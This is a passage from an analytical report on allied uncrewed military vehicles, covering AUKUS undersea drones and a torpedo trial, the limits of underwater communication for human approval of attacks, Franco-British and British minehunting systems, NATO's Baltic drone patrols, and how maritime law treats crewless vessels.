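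The UK Government also promises shared standards, operational concepts agreed by all three countries, and common control systems. To use an ally's payload, a vehicle needs a bay that fits it and must supply it with power and exchange data with it. Its operators also need a control station that can operate the payload. If British software had no command for arming an Australian mine, Excalibur could carry the mine but not use it. A common control system would solve that problem and also let an Australian operator direct a British vehicle, so the partners will need a way to limit which orders each country's operators can send.

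Export rules, which often slow this kind of sharing, have become less of an obstacle. Nockels said companies and researchers can now send most military goods and technology between the three countries without a licence, and that Australian exporters had already sent more than A$460 million worth this way. Some technologies are still on an excluded list, which the three governments are trying to shorten.

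Britain was the first to name its contribution. Naval Today's *Three new sensor payloads to help AUKUS UUVs detect underwater threats* (2026) reported in November that Britain will lead work on three payloads for all three fleets. One is a synthetic aperture sonar, which combines echoes from successive positions into an image as sharp as one from a much longer sonar. Another is a submarine-detecting sensor that a vehicle can leave behind. The third is a "non-kinetic effector", which usually means a device that disrupts a target without striking it, though Britain has not said what this one does.

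These payloads are supposed to classify threats as well as detect them, so a Ghost Shark could carry an Australian weapon and rely on a British sensor to identify the target. If the identification were wrong, it might be hard to say which country was responsible.

### Mines, drones and hidden supplies

Australia revealed three Ghost Shark payloads on 19 October 2026 at Anduril's factory in Sydney. The announcement coincided with Maritime Big Play Pacific, an AUKUS exercise near San Diego. The government said some of its new payloads would take part in the exercise but did not identify them, so the unveiling does not show that all three worked at sea.

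The most heavily armed version carries sea mines, and Conroy said one Ghost Shark could release 12 at a time. David Goodrich, Anduril Australia's chief executive, argued that laying mines with Ghost Shark could cost less and put fewer people at risk than using a crewed vessel. He has a commercial interest in the claim, but his point about risk is hard to dispute because a minelayer may have to approach an enemy harbour.

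Arthur (2026), in *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads*, identified the second payload as a swarm of Altius-600 loitering munitions. Conroy said the munitions could gather intelligence or carry out strikes. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Shown Launching Aerial Drones For The First Time*, reported that a video showed a 12-tube launcher and two masts that the vehicle can raise. The third payload is a container that stores equipment and supplies under water for later use.

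The drones are easier to keep under human control than the mines. Once an Altius is in the air, it can send pictures by radio and an operator can approve or forbid its attack, even if nobody can contact the submarine that launched it. Anduril's chief executive has said that an operator makes that decision. With a mine, a person's last chance to decide usually comes before the vehicle releases it.

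Maritime Big Play is a series of AUKUS exercises with uncrewed vehicles. The 2024 edition, at Jervis Bay on Australia's east coast, involved about 30 uncrewed aircraft, vessels, submersibles and floating sensors. According to the Royal Navy (2024), one purpose was to prove that the three navies could control each other's equipment. In late 2025 the partners used Speartooth to test payloads from all three countries. In San Diego they practised hunting submarines, resupplying forces under threat and operating on the seabed. Britain contributed 13 surface vehicles and four underwater gliders. Naval Today's report on the exercise lists what the partners tested but gives no results.

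### Excalibur under orders from Australia

In July 2025, during Exercise Talisman Sabre, operators at a centre in Australia more than 10,000 miles from Excalibur's home in Plymouth controlled the vessel while it was submerged in British waters. The Royal Navy (2025) called this the first time Britain and Australia had demonstrated the "interchangeability" of such vehicles.

The trial was only a limited test of interchangeability, because Barton reports that the operators were from the Royal Navy. They controlled a British vehicle from an Australian building, which shows that the control station can be almost anywhere. That would be useful if an attack closed the one in Britain. An Australian crew taking over the vehicle, or a British crew taking over a Ghost Shark, would have been a better test of interchangeability.

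The distance adds little difficulty, because a signal in a fibre-optic cable crosses 10,000 miles in about 0.08 seconds. Sound in seawater travels only about 120 metres in that time. Almost all the difficulty lies between the surface and the vehicle, and the Royal Navy's account does not include how the orders got through the water. Excalibur could have received them through a sound link, a cable to a buoy or an antenna near the surface, and each would affect its ability to hide differently. The account also omits which orders the operators sent and how often, so it is unclear whether they steered Excalibur or gave it a task and waited.

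During the same exercise, the AUKUS partners worked separately with Japan on communication by sound. Nockels said they used it to give an uncrewed vehicle tasks without making it surface. This ability is more relevant to a war patrol than the distance record, but he did not say how far the messages travelled or how long they were.

### The torpedo launch

On 13 September 2026, at the British Underwater Test and Evaluation Centre (BUTEC) range off the north-west coast of Scotland, Excalibur launched a Mk 48, the US Navy's heavyweight torpedo for use against ships and submarines. The British government said neither country had launched a heavyweight torpedo from an uncrewed underwater vessel before (Allison, 2026, *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland*).

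British officials called this launch a "live firing", but the US Navy specified that it used an exercise torpedo, which was not meant to explode.

The US Navy approved the work as Project Broadsword in February 2026 (Rafidiarimanda, 2026, *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*). The launch came seven months later, which is fast for a heavyweight weapon on a foreign vessel. The torpedo was already an allied product, which helped. NAVSEA, the command that buys the US Navy's ships and their weapons, runs a joint programme office with Australia for heavyweight torpedoes. All three AUKUS countries therefore contributed to the equipment, although only two took part in the launch.

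Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) reported that the trial validated the mechanical, electrical and software connections between the weapon and the vehicle. A Mk 48 is a large load for Excalibur, at nearly six metres long and more than 1.5 tonnes, about half the vehicle's length and a twelfth of its weight. The vehicle had to hold the torpedo securely, release it cleanly and stay stable afterwards. The electrical connection has to power the weapon and send it data before launch. The software on the vehicle and the weapon has to process the settings, such as course and search depth, and then the command to fire, in compatible ways.

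Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* adds that engineers fitted Excalibur with a system to "fire and control" the torpedo, and that the experiment took three weeks. Shephard identifies the weapon as a Mod 4, while Rafidiarimanda, relying on another British outlet, says it was the newer Mod 7. The two have different sonars and software, so if it was a Mod 4, engineers may have to repeat some of the software work for current weapons.

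Neither Naval Today nor Rafidiarimanda reports who gave the launch order. Someone may have sent it from a control room or a nearby ship, or Excalibur may have fired at a point its operators had programmed beforehand. Range staff would normally insist on being able to stop a launch, but that safety rule may not resemble control in combat. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, said the test validated a "shared vision for true interchangeability", which is fair about the hardware but does not establish who ordered the launch.

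The trial was meant to prove the connections, not to test target selection. The published accounts do not mention a target or describe Excalibur finding a ship, identifying it or choosing it over another. A vehicle that could not tell a frigate from a ferry could pass the same test, because the torpedo would leave the tube in the same way.

Ukraine had already used an uncrewed undersea vehicle, the "Sub Sea Baby", as a weapon against the Russian fleet in the Black Sea, according to Rafidiarimanda.

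### Why orders barely get through

Seawater conducts electricity, and so it absorbs radio waves. The distance in which it reduces a wave to about 37 per cent of its strength is roughly

d ≈ 250 / √f

where d is in metres and f is the frequency in hertz. For the VHF radios that ships use, at about 156 million hertz, d is two centimetres. Twenty centimetres of water therefore weakens the signal more than 20,000 times.

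Lower-frequency radio signals reach deeper into seawater. Navies broadcast orders to crewed submarines at around 20,000 hertz, where the skin depth d is nearly 1.8 metres and a powerful signal is still readable 10 or 20 metres down. These broadcasts carry little data, and transmitting them takes antennas hundreds of metres across or high, so an uncrewed submarine could receive an order this way but not reply the same way.

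Sound travels much further through water than radio does, but slowly, at about 1,500 metres a second. Over 30 kilometres a message takes 20 seconds, and a question and its answer take 40. A ship at 20 knots moves about 400 metres in those 40 seconds. A radio signal in air would cover the same 30 kilometres in a ten-thousandth of a second.

Sound's low data rate is an even bigger problem than the delay. Rates vary greatly with distance and sea conditions, but suppose a link over 30 kilometres carries 100 bits a second. A brief report giving a ship's position, course, speed and probable type might need 200 bits, which would take two seconds to send. A sonar image of 100 kilobytes would take more than two hours. Messages also need a code to prove that they are genuine, since an enemy could record an order and play it back. A 128-bit code would add more than a second. Some messages never arrive,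 because layers of warmer and colder water bend the sound away and echoes from the seabed blur it.

The AUKUS governments know this is a weak point. In 2025 they held an innovation competition on undersea communication and the control of autonomous systems, and Nockels said it drew more than 275 proposals. Three Australian companies won contracts worth over A$6 million in total, compared with A$1.7 billion for Ghost Shark, and were due to demonstrate their technology in 2026. At an exercise off Hawaii in July 2026, the Australian and American navies tried out an acoustic communication system called Rock Lobster, according to Rafidiarimanda.

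One partial remedy is a relay, such as a buoy or a surface drone, with a radio above the water and a sound link below. If the relay is three kilometres from the submarine, a question and its answer take four seconds to travel between them, and the ship moves about 40 metres in that time. The shorter link can also carry more data. But somebody has to put the relay there, and an enemy who finds it will know roughly where to look for the submarine.

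### Asking permission by sound

Suppose a torpedo-armed vehicle is waiting outside an enemy port for a particular minelaying ship. Its sonar detects a vessel ten kilometres away, and its software matches the sound to a recording of the minelayer. Its commander is 30 kilometres away and has set it to request permission before firing.

The report takes two seconds to send and 20 to arrive. If the commander thinks for a minute and replies, the vehicle receives the reply about 100 seconds after sending the report, by which time the ship has moved a kilometre. A homing torpedo can easily make up that distance, so the delay alone does not rule out human approval.

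Delay can still cause a mistake if the commander approves an attack on a position. A ferry following one kilometre behind the minelayer at the same speed will be at the reported position by the time the approval arrives. The commander therefore has to approve an attack on the vessel the software is tracking, and the software has to keep following that vessel's sound without confusing it with the ferry's.

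The commander would also have little information, so the approval would add very little assurance that the software has recognised the ship correctly. The commander would get only a ship type and perhaps a confidence figure, and could not check either against the original sound. The designers of the Future Combat Air System worried about how an operator should judge even a video image with a heatmap and a confidence figure.

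It is more valuable when the commander knows something that the vehicle does not. A patrol aircraft may have seen the minelayer in port an hour ago, or coastal radar may show a ferry where the vehicle reports a warship. A 200-bit message is enough for this purpose if it includes an accurate position.

However, sending the request badly compromises the vehicle's stealth, because sound spreads in many directions. The ship in this example is closer than the commander, so the request reaches it in about seven seconds, 13 seconds before it reaches the commander. The crew may not be able to read the message, but an unexplained signal from the sea outside a port is reason enough to turn around or call for help. Directional or very quiet transmissions reduce this risk, but they usually have a shorter range or carry less data.

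### Coming up to ask

The vehicle could instead rise until a mast is above the water and communicate by satellite. Ghost Shark has two masts, and if one carries an antenna, the vehicle could send pictures and recordings within seconds. It could also receive the positions that merchant ships broadcast. Of all the ways to consult the commander, this gives the commander the best chance of noticing a mistake.

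An ascent from 100 metres at half a metre a second takes 200 seconds, during which a ship at 20 knots moves about two kilometres. The vehicle may lose track of the ship on the way up. An enemy can spot the mast on radar, detect the radio transmission or jam the reply. These dangers are greatest close to an enemy port, where the targets are.

Surfacing for approval is therefore a poor way to authorise a shot at a moving ship, but a reasonable one for decisions that can wait. A Ghost Shark with 12 mines could surface 50 kilometres from a harbour, signal that it was ready and wait for an order to continue. If the government had agreed to a ceasefire that morning, commanders could call off the mission before any mines were laid. The approval would be some hours old when the vehicle released its first mine. The seabed would be the same, but the traffic above it might have changed.

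### Authority given in advance

The stealthiest option is for a commander to authorise the vehicle, before it departs, to attack without further approval within a set area and period and only against a set type of target. The vehicle then does not need to transmit, and an enemy cannot defeat it by jamming. Under the US directive, it would be an autonomous weapon if it selected its own target within those limits.

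How safe this is depends heavily on the limits and on how many other ships are about. Suppose the commander authorises attacks for 48 hours in waters where 200 merchant ships will pass and one enemy minelayer is likely to appear. The software recognises the minelayer 90 per cent of the time and mistakes a merchant ship for it only one per cent of the time. On average it will produce two false matches and 0.9 correct ones:

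2 / (2 + 0.9) ≈ 69 per cent

More than two-thirds of the matches would be merchant ships, even though the software correctly rejects about 99 in every 100 of them. If intelligence narrowed the minelayer's departure to a six-hour window in which only 25 merchant ships would pass, the expected number of false matches would fall to 0.25, and merchant ships would make up about 22 per cent of matches. That share is much lower than before with the same software, but still far too high for most commanders to accept.

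These figures are invented, and a real system could do much better by combining several kinds of evidence. The figures still show why the three limits have to work together. A short period helps only if someone knows when the target will come, and a narrow target type is useful only to the extent that the system can recognise it reliably. Closing an area to merchant traffic may improve safety more than any change to the software, but it could also alert the enemy that something is there.

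The type of target matters especially. There are practically no merchant submarines, so a vehicle that may attack only submerged submarines is very unlikely to hit civilians. Its most likely mistake would be to sink a friendly or neutral submarine. Navies keep the positions of their submarines secret, often even from allies, and guard recordings of the sounds they make. An Australian vehicle could recognise a French submarine as friendly only if somebody had given it the means. Ghost Sharks and other allied UUVs will add to the objects it must not attack.

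Authority given in advance can still be revocable. The vehicle can receive a coded sound, or a low-frequency radio broadcast if it is shallow enough, and stay hidden because it does not have to transmit. The designers have to decide what it should do when it receives no message. They could let the authority stand until a stop order arrives, but if that order were lost, the vehicle might carry out an attack that the commander had tried to prevent. Or they could make the authority expire unless the vehicle receives a renewal every few hours. A lost renewal would then make the navy miss an opportunity, and an enemy could keep the vehicle from attacking by jamming the broadcasts.

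Expiry seems clearly better for a ship in busy waters, because sinking a ferry by mistake is irreversible, while a missed minelayer may come out again. A commander whose own fleet depended on stopping an enemy submarine might reasonably choose the opposite. None of the AUKUS governments has published which arrangement it would use for an armed Ghost Shark, or whether it would let one attack without first requesting permission.

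### What mines and homing torpedoes already do

Defenders of autonomous submarines can point out that for more than a century navies have used weapons they could not recall. A sea mine explodes when a ship touches it or when it detects a change in sound, magnetism or water pressure, without anyone approving the explosion. A homing torpedo steers itself for at least part of its run. Defence Today's *Royal Navy successfully tests next-generation Spearfish torpedo* (2025) reports that the British Spearfish is guided through a wire or by its own sonar. The Royal Navy says the upgraded version has a fibre-optic link to the submarine that fired it. If the link breaks, the torpedo can continue without it.

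How long these weapons act alone, and what someone knew when they launched them, varies enormously.

| Weapon | Last human decision | Time it may act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedo from a crewed submarine | A crew picks a contact it is tracking | About 13 minutes, for a 20-kilometre run at 50 knots |
| Uncrewed submarine that asks by sound | A commander approves a reported contact | 20 seconds for the reply, then the torpedo's run |
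| Uncrewed submarine with authority in advance | A commander sets area, time and target type | 48 hours in the example above |
| Sea mine | A commander chooses where to lay it and how to set it | Weeks or months |

The torpedo is a weak precedent for letting an uncrewed submarine fire on its own during a two-day patrol. The crew that fires a torpedo has usually studied the target for some time, and 13 minutes later the same ship is probably still the nearest one. An uncrewed submarine authorised in advance to attack would fire at a ship that no person had heard on sonar.

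Mines are a closer match. The submarine seems to have some advantages over them, since it can use better sensors, leave after a set time and perhaps receive an order to stop. But a minefield stays in place, so a government can announce it and ships can go around it. Nobody can mark a moving submarine on a chart, and it can follow a ship out of the area where its commander expected the enemy unless its navigation system prevents it.

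The nearest precedent is CAPTOR, an American Cold War mine that lay moored in deep water, listened for submarines and released a homing torpedo when it detected one. No one had to approve the launch. The US Navy accepted this for a weapon that stayed where it was laid and attacked only submarines. Excalibur can move, and the Mk 48 torpedo also works against surface ships, so an Excalibur armed with one would have neither restriction unless its operators imposed them.

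Ghost Shark's mines raise the issue both when the vehicle lays them and afterwards. Once laid, they act as mines always have, but the old precedent assumed that a crew had placed them. If the commander has fixed the 12 positions, the vehicle only delivers the mines. If its mission autonomy may shift them because of an obstacle or a patrol boat, software determines which ships will pass over them. A shift of 500 metres could move a mine from a naval channel into a ferry channel. The simplest safeguard is to have the vehicle bring its mines home when it cannot reach the chosen position.

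### Project Cutlass

The next set of tests, Project Cutlass, has no public date. It will use Anduril's Dive-XL, which Rafidiarimanda calls Ghost Shark's "little brother". Naval Today reports that the US Navy and its partners plan to examine data for integrating more advanced payloads, command and control, and "tactical employment scenarios".

Moving from Excalibur to the Dive-XL brings the work closer to a vehicle that navies will buy. What engineers learn about fitting a Mk 48 torpedo to the Dive-XL should be useful for Ghost Shark. Australia already owns the Mk 48 but has not said that it will arm Ghost Shark with it.

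Command and control is the part of Cutlass most likely to answer the questions the Scottish launch left open. The partners will have to settle which control stations can send a launch order, how the vehicle checks that the order is genuine, and whether the country that owns the vehicle can refuse a launch that the torpedo's owner wants. They could test all of this on an empty range with a good link. A harder test would put a target ship among several others, interrupt the link after the vehicle has asked for permission, and have the commander change the order while the vehicle is out of contact.

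## Autonomous surface vessels: minehunting, Baltic patrols and the law of the sea

An uncrewed boat's antennas stay above water, so its operators can watch live video and send it orders at almost any moment, which is impossible with a submerged Ghost Shark submarine. Allied navies use such boats mostly to hunt mines and watch shipping. In the Maritime Mine Counter Measures programme (MMCM), France and Britain have developed a boat, a towed sonar and a robot that destroys mines. In the Baltic, NATO allies have pooled uncrewed vessels to guard cables. Uncrewed boats share busy waters with other ships under rules written on the assumption that every vessel has people aboard.

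### The Franco-British minehunter

France and Britain agreed in 2012 to cooperate on mine countermeasures, according to Shephard Media's *French-UK mine countermeasure contract awarded*. Thales, the French electronics company leading the work, signed the contract on 27 March 2015 with the Organisation for Joint Armament Co-operation (OCCAR), which manages arms projects for several European governments. Army Recognition reported that the contract also fixed prices for two later stages, covering manufacture and trials, which the two governments could choose to order.

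Joint funding of a single machine failed with the Future Combat Air System. It was easier with the minehunting programme because both navies wanted to keep sailors out of minefields and the programme cost far less. Army Recognition puts the total at €430 million and Britain's share at about £184 million, or £46 million for each of its four systems.

The 12-metre boat comes from the American company L3Harris, according to Scott's *UK receives first MMCM primary system under MHC Block 1*. It tows a Thales sonar that views each object from several angles, and it can carry the Multi-Shot Mine Neutralisation System (MuMNS), a disposal robot from Sweden's Saab. Operators work in a portable centre on a ship or ashore. The system can clear mines in waves of up to about 2.5 metres, according to the Royal Navy's *All set for Adventure as second autonomous mine warfare ‘primary system’* (2026).

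The French Navy received its first production boat on 19 December 2024, with an operations centre in Brest, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Livraison par la DGA du premier drone de surface* (2025). Britain accepted Ariadne in March 2025, and France accepted its second boat, Rigel, that October. Britain's second boat, Adventure, arrived on 27 March 2026, exactly eleven years after the contract.

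The MuMNS robot has been the slowest part. Saab officials promised the first ones by the end of 2019, according to Shephard Media's *UK and French MuMNS arriving end of 2019*. By January 2021 the date had slipped to 2022, according to ASDNews' *Saab Signs Contract on MuMNS for Franco-British MMCM Program* (2021). Saab did not achieve a successful live firing in realistic conditions until 2025, in a Swedish lake. When Adventure arrived, OCCAR (2026) wrote that its remotely operated vehicle would allow "mine neutralisation training at sea". In July, OCCAR ordered an interim disposal system from Saab to meet Britain's urgent needs. The reference to training and the interim order suggest that Britain had a working minehunter before it had a MuMNS ready for live mines.

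Minehunting became urgent in 2026, when Iran mined the Strait of Hormuz during its war with the United States and Israel. Schuler's *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape* (2026) reported in June that Britain and France had prepared a clearance mission of up to 15 countries, to start after a political agreement. By then, Ariadne was aboard RFA Lyme Bay, a support ship that the Royal Navy had turned into a minehunting base. New attacks on shipping in July set the plan back, according to Bloomberg's *Hormuz Strikes Threaten Progress on Europe’s De-mining Mission* (2026).

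Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, told Parliament that June that two of the four British systems had arrived and one was in service. He expected the other two by the end of the year, according to Parallel Parliament's *Minesweepers* (2026). In Forces News' *Gulf left without Royal Navy minehunters*, Matthew Savill of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, described the uncrewed force in the Gulf as experimental and the conversion of the support ship as a "crisis response". Britain had withdrawn its last crewed minehunter from the region about a year before. France faces a similar gap at home because it will retire six of its eight minehunters by 2030, before their replacements enter service, according to the Assemblée nationale, the French lower house.

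In *France, UK embrace fully drone-based naval mine hunting with new tech* (Ruitenberg, 2024), a Thales manager said that Belgium, the Netherlands and the United States were also keeping crews out of minefields, while Germany and Italy were staying with crewed minehunters and adding drones.

### Clearing one mine

Ruitenberg's account, Scott's *MMCM neutraliser completes first live firing from ROV* and Defence Industry Europe's *OCCAR reports successful sea mine neutralisation trial using Saab’s autonomous technology* together describe the main steps of a mine clearance.

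| Step | What the machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The boat follows its route, lowers the sonar and tows it | Set the area and watch from the operations centre |
| Detect | Software processes the sonar images | Judge which objects could be mines |
| Identify | The boat lowers the robot on a cable | Study the robot's pictures |
| Attach | The robot nails an explosive charge to the mine | Control the robot |
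| Withdraw | The robot moves to a safe distance, or on to another mine | Check that the area is clear |
| Detonate | The charge explodes on a sound signal or when a timer runs out | Send the signal, or set the timer beforehand |

The robot carries three charges, so it can deal with three mines before it returns to the boat.

Defence Industry Europe calls MMCM "fully autonomous", but neither it nor Scott identifies who approves the charge. The clearest account of that decision concerns a simpler British system, Project Mako. The Royal Navy put Mako together in six months for £5 million by fitting two workboats with remote controls and adding disposal robots designed for the oil and gas industry. In *Project Mako mine killer offers rapid deployment option*, Willett (2026) describes how an underwater drone first surveys the area for possible mines. A boat then sails itself to the spot along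 a planned route and lowers the robot. Up to four people watch the operation on large screens in a remote centre and use hand-held controllers to manoeuvre the robot and destroy the mine. The Navy demonstrated the system with live explosives at Portland on 3 December 2026.

Mako therefore has a human in the loop for every explosion, and MMCM probably does too, since its robot is also remotely operated. How late the operators can still call off an explosion depends on the detonator. They can hold back if a fishing boat enters the area when they set off the charge with a sound signal, but with a timer they have to judge in advance that the area will stay clear.

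Approval also protects against only one kind of mistake. An operator who looks at the robot's pictures can prevent an explosion beside a pipeline, but has no chance to correct the software or the analysts when they overlook a mine. Suppose an enemy has laid 20 mines in a channel and the searchers have a 95 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance that they find all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so there is a 64 per cent chance that the first tanker will enter a channel with at least one live mine in it. A second, independent search would cut that to about 5 per cent, but the same layer of mud can hide a mine from both searches.

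The detection rate therefore matters more to a shipowner than how much control humans have over the charge. The Royal Navy tested the accuracy of Ariadne's sonar on a seabed target that one of its survey ships had recently mapped, but its account of the trial gives no detection rate. Naval Technology reports that Thales's analysis software processes sonar data up to four times faster. Commanders could use the time saved to search again, or they might be tempted to declare a channel open sooner.

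### Task Force X in the Baltic

NATO set up Task Force X in January 2025, at the same time as Baltic Sentry, its operation to protect undersea cables and pipelines. Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that develops new equipment and methods, ran the task force and invited bids from industry. By March, the command had selected its first four naval drones for missions, according to Naval News' *NATO ACT deploys unmanned vehicles for surveillance in the Baltic Sea*.

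In June 2025 the allies operated air, surface and undersea systems together for three weeks. NATO Allied Command Transformation counted more than 70 systems, while Defense News (2025) counted over 60, American and French. The allies used them to patrol, watch narrow passages and cables, and practise intercepting suspicious ships. The systems included four Voyagers, ten-metre surface vessels from the American company Saildrone. Saildrone said the Voyagers helped track ships of Russia's "shadow fleet", the tankers that Moscow uses to get around sanctions.

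Ownership of the vessels is not entirely clear. Saildrone's *Unmanned, Unmatched* says the company itself operates the Voyagers, while NATO's transformation command leads the mission and its Maritime Command supports it. Two operational headquarters, Maritime Command and the joint force command at Brunssum in the Netherlands, run Baltic Sentry. None of these accounts names the person who could send a given boat to follow a tanker, or says who owned each of the other vessels.

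The second phase, which began in late 2025, gives states more responsibility. NATO Allied Command Transformation describes itself in *Task Force X Baltic Phase II* (2025) as a "facilitator and integrator" that supplies a shared data system, while governments lead and invest their own money. A country can share what its boats detect and still decide where they go. Sweden has started its own Task Force X programme, and the plan was to open regional operations centres in Denmark and Sweden by mid-2026. NATO began a similar effort in the Arctic in June 2026 (NATO, 2026).

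The results so far are promising for surveillance. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026), the June 2025 fleet tracked hundreds of vessels a day, and its uncrewed vessels cost a third as much as comparable coverage by frigates. The systems were available 75 per cent of the time for eight hours a day. If that means six useful hours a day from each one, NATO would need four to watch one stretch of cable around the clock. Saildrone says its vessels were the only ones that needed no human intervention on site, which implies that the others did. A Voyager also cannot put sailors aboard a ship that is dragging its anchor across a cable, as a frigate can.

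NATO naval spokesman Tim Pietrak said in June 2026 that the alliance responded to suspicious incidents in the Baltic 17 times faster than before, according to BlackSeaNews' *У НАТО кажуть про різке скорочення часу реакції на інциденти*. He also said deliberate damage to cables and pipelines had fallen sharply. The drones may have helped, but crewed warships were also patrolling the same waters.

### What the degrees of autonomy mean

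Officials often describe these boats by a "degree" of autonomy. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, distinguishes four:

1. The crew is aboard, and software automates some tasks or advises them.
2. People elsewhere control the ship, with seafarers aboard who can take over.
3. People elsewhere control the ship, with nobody aboard.
4. The ship's own system makes decisions and determines what to do.

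The first three degrees of autonomy depend on where people are, while the fourth depends on whether software makes the decisions. In June 2026 the Royal Navy said it had completed "degree four autonomy trials" aboard its experimental ship XV Patrick Blackett, according to Dee in *Royal Navy trials ship XV Patrick Blackett conducts Nyan OWE launch*. The ship is crewed, so the label must refer to decisions that software made, presumably about navigation, while sailors were there to take over. Dee does not report which decisions those were or whether anyone intervened.

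"Degree three" is an even looser term. A Navy official called Ariadne the Navy's first "Degree 3 autonomous vessel", and Shephard Media's *UK Royal Navy begins training with autonomous mine counter measures vessel* explained this as "essentially full self-driving" with an operator always present. The maritime organization's definition requires only remote control and no one on board, so a vessel that someone steers constantly with a joystick also qualifies. Mako's "degree three" is between the two, because its boats follow waypoints that people have planned.

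None of the four degrees covers weapons, so a degree-three boat could carry a gun that fires by itself, and a degree-four boat may be unarmed. Patrick Blackett also launched a Nyan, a one-way attack drone, that June. The drone followed a flight profile that someone had set from the bridge and came down in the sea as planned, regardless of who was steering the ship.

### A look-out with nobody aboard

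The 1972 collision regulations apply to every vessel at sea, including warships. Rule 5 requires a proper look-out "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means" to allow a full appraisal of the situation and the risk of collision.

On a strict reading, sight and hearing are human senses that a person must use aboard the vessel. The rule's drafters certainly had a sailor on a bridge in mind. They also added "all available means" to sight and hearing, so radar alone cannot replace those senses.

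Under the more permissive reading, the look-out can be ashore because the rule does not specify where the look-out must stand. A trained operator receiving pictures and sound from the boat's cameras and microphones can see and hear, possibly better at night than a tired sailor could. This argument is persuasive when one person is watching one boat and the link works. The Mako centre receives live camera pictures, radar and the positions that ships broadcast, but Willett does not mention microphones. In fog, when ships sound their horns, an operator there might have radar but be unable to hear them.

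A third reading would let software keep the look-out alone, as a degree-four ship requires. This reading has the least support in the text, because a "full appraisal" implies judgment about what another captain is likely to do. American drone boats have collided during trials. Governments cannot simply exempt their own boats from the look-out requirement. Rule 1 lets them adapt the requirements on lights, shapes and sound signals for unusual vessels, but not the one on the look-out.

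In practice, navies have avoided testing the argument. People were aboard Ariadne during its trials off Dorset "as a safety measure" (Royal Navy, 2026), although the boat does not need them. The rules also give minehunters a privilege that boats patrolling the Baltic lack. A vessel clearing mines can show three green lights, or three black balls by day, to warn others to stay 1,000 metres away, and most other ships must keep out of its way.

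### Whether an empty boat can be a warship

Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries their markings, is commanded by a commissioned officer, and is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

A vessel that meets the definition of a warship is immune from other states' jurisdiction, so no foreign navy may board or seize it in peacetime. In a war at sea, it may also attack or capture enemy vessels, which by long custom only warships and military aircraft may do. States adopted this restriction to end privateering, in which private ships attacked merchant vessels for profit. In 1907 they required any merchant ship converted for war to have a commissioned commander and a disciplined crew, and the convention's wording comes from that requirement.

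On a literal reading, a boat with nobody aboard has no crew and so is not a warship. Others read the old rule by its purpose, which was to ensure that somebody answerable to a state was responsible for the violence. Naval operators under military discipline can meet that purpose from a control room. The US Navy's 2022 handbook on the law of naval operations took this view and accepted remote command and crewing. The purposive reading seems the better one for a boat with its own operators. It becomes strained when one officer commands thirty boats that mostly run themselves, because the "crew" is then little more than the people who update the software.

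Some lawyers avoid the question by treating the boat as equipment of the ship that deployed it, like a torpedo or a ship's launch. That works for a boat deployed from a destroyer. But Ariadne's mother ship, Lyme Bay, is not a warship, because it belongs to the Royal Fleet Auxiliary, whose sailors are civilians. Royal Navy personnel operate Ariadne, which would help under the purposive reading but not under this one. This approach also doesn't cover a boat that operators control from a building in Brest, because it has no mother ship.

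The uncertainty matters little for minehunting. Destroying a mine is not an attack on a ship, and the convention gives immunity to ships that a state owns or operates solely for non-commercial government work. Ariadne qualifies for this immunity with or without a crew. A vessel that a company both owns and operates under contract, as Saildrone's may be, has a weaker claim to it.

Foreign navies have already tested these claims. In August 2022 an Iranian ship began towing an American Saildrone in the Gulf and released it after a US Navy patrol ship and helicopter arrived. Days later an Iranian frigate picked up two more in the Red Sea. Iran said the drones endangered shipping, which shifted the dispute from immunity to collisions. When China took a US Navy underwater glider in 2016, the Pentagon called it a "sovereign immune vessel" and China returned it within days. Washington could insist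 on immunity in these cases without proving that the drones were warships, but an armed drone boat would need warship status to sink an enemy freighter lawfully.

### When the link fails

While its radio works, a surface vessel can send data far faster than a submerged submarine. A 100-kilobyte sonar image takes more than two hours to send through the water by sound at 100 bits a second, but less than a tenth of a second over a satellite link of 10 million bits a second. An operator can therefore look at the object and ask for another picture from a different side before deciding.

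The Earth's curve limits direct radio much more for boats than for aircraft, because a boat's antenna is low. In kilometres the range is roughly

d ≈ 4.1 (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. A boat with a 5-metre mast and a ship with a 30-metre one can stay in contact to about 32 kilometres. Beyond that the boat needs a relay.

An enemy close to the boat can jam the signal from a distant controller. If both transmit with equal power in all directions, the signal from a jammer 10 kilometres away is nine times as strong at the boat as the signal from a controller 30 kilometres away. Directional antennas that point up at a satellite are harder to jam from the surface. Thales advertises "cyber resilient" communications for its minehunting boats, but this describes protection against hacking, not jamming. Jamming of satellite navigation, which is common in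 the Baltic, leaves the operator with pictures and control, but the boat may report the wrong position. A minehunter that does so will mark the mines it finds in the wrong place on the chart.

A surface boat that loses contact can stop, unlike a jet in flight. In a minefield with no other vessels, that is probably the safest response. In a shipping lane, a stationary boat without lights is a hazard. If it instead continues at 15 knots for ten minutes, it travels more than four and a half kilometres with nobody watching. On the permissive reading of Rule 5, the boat has no look-out once the operator stops receiving pictures. A disposal charge triggered by a sound signal stays on the mine until somebody returns, but one on a timer keeps counting down.

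Jamming would matter most for armed boats like the autonomous jet skis of the Pentagon's Project Whiplash. If one kept attacking after its supervisor lost contact, it would be very hard to argue that a commissioned officer was in command of it.

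## Robotic ground vehicles in AUKUS trials and European programmes

An uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) can stop where it is if it loses contact with its operator, as a minehunting boat can, but on land many other things are likely to stop it before that happens. The AUKUS partners have tested target-recognition software that can move from one country's drones to another's, and in Australia they tested robotic vehicles under electronic attack. The Estonian company Milrem Robotics leads an EU-funded effort to give ground robots a common architecture. Ukraine uses ground robots every day, in far larger numbers than any of these trials.

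### Why land is harder than air or sea

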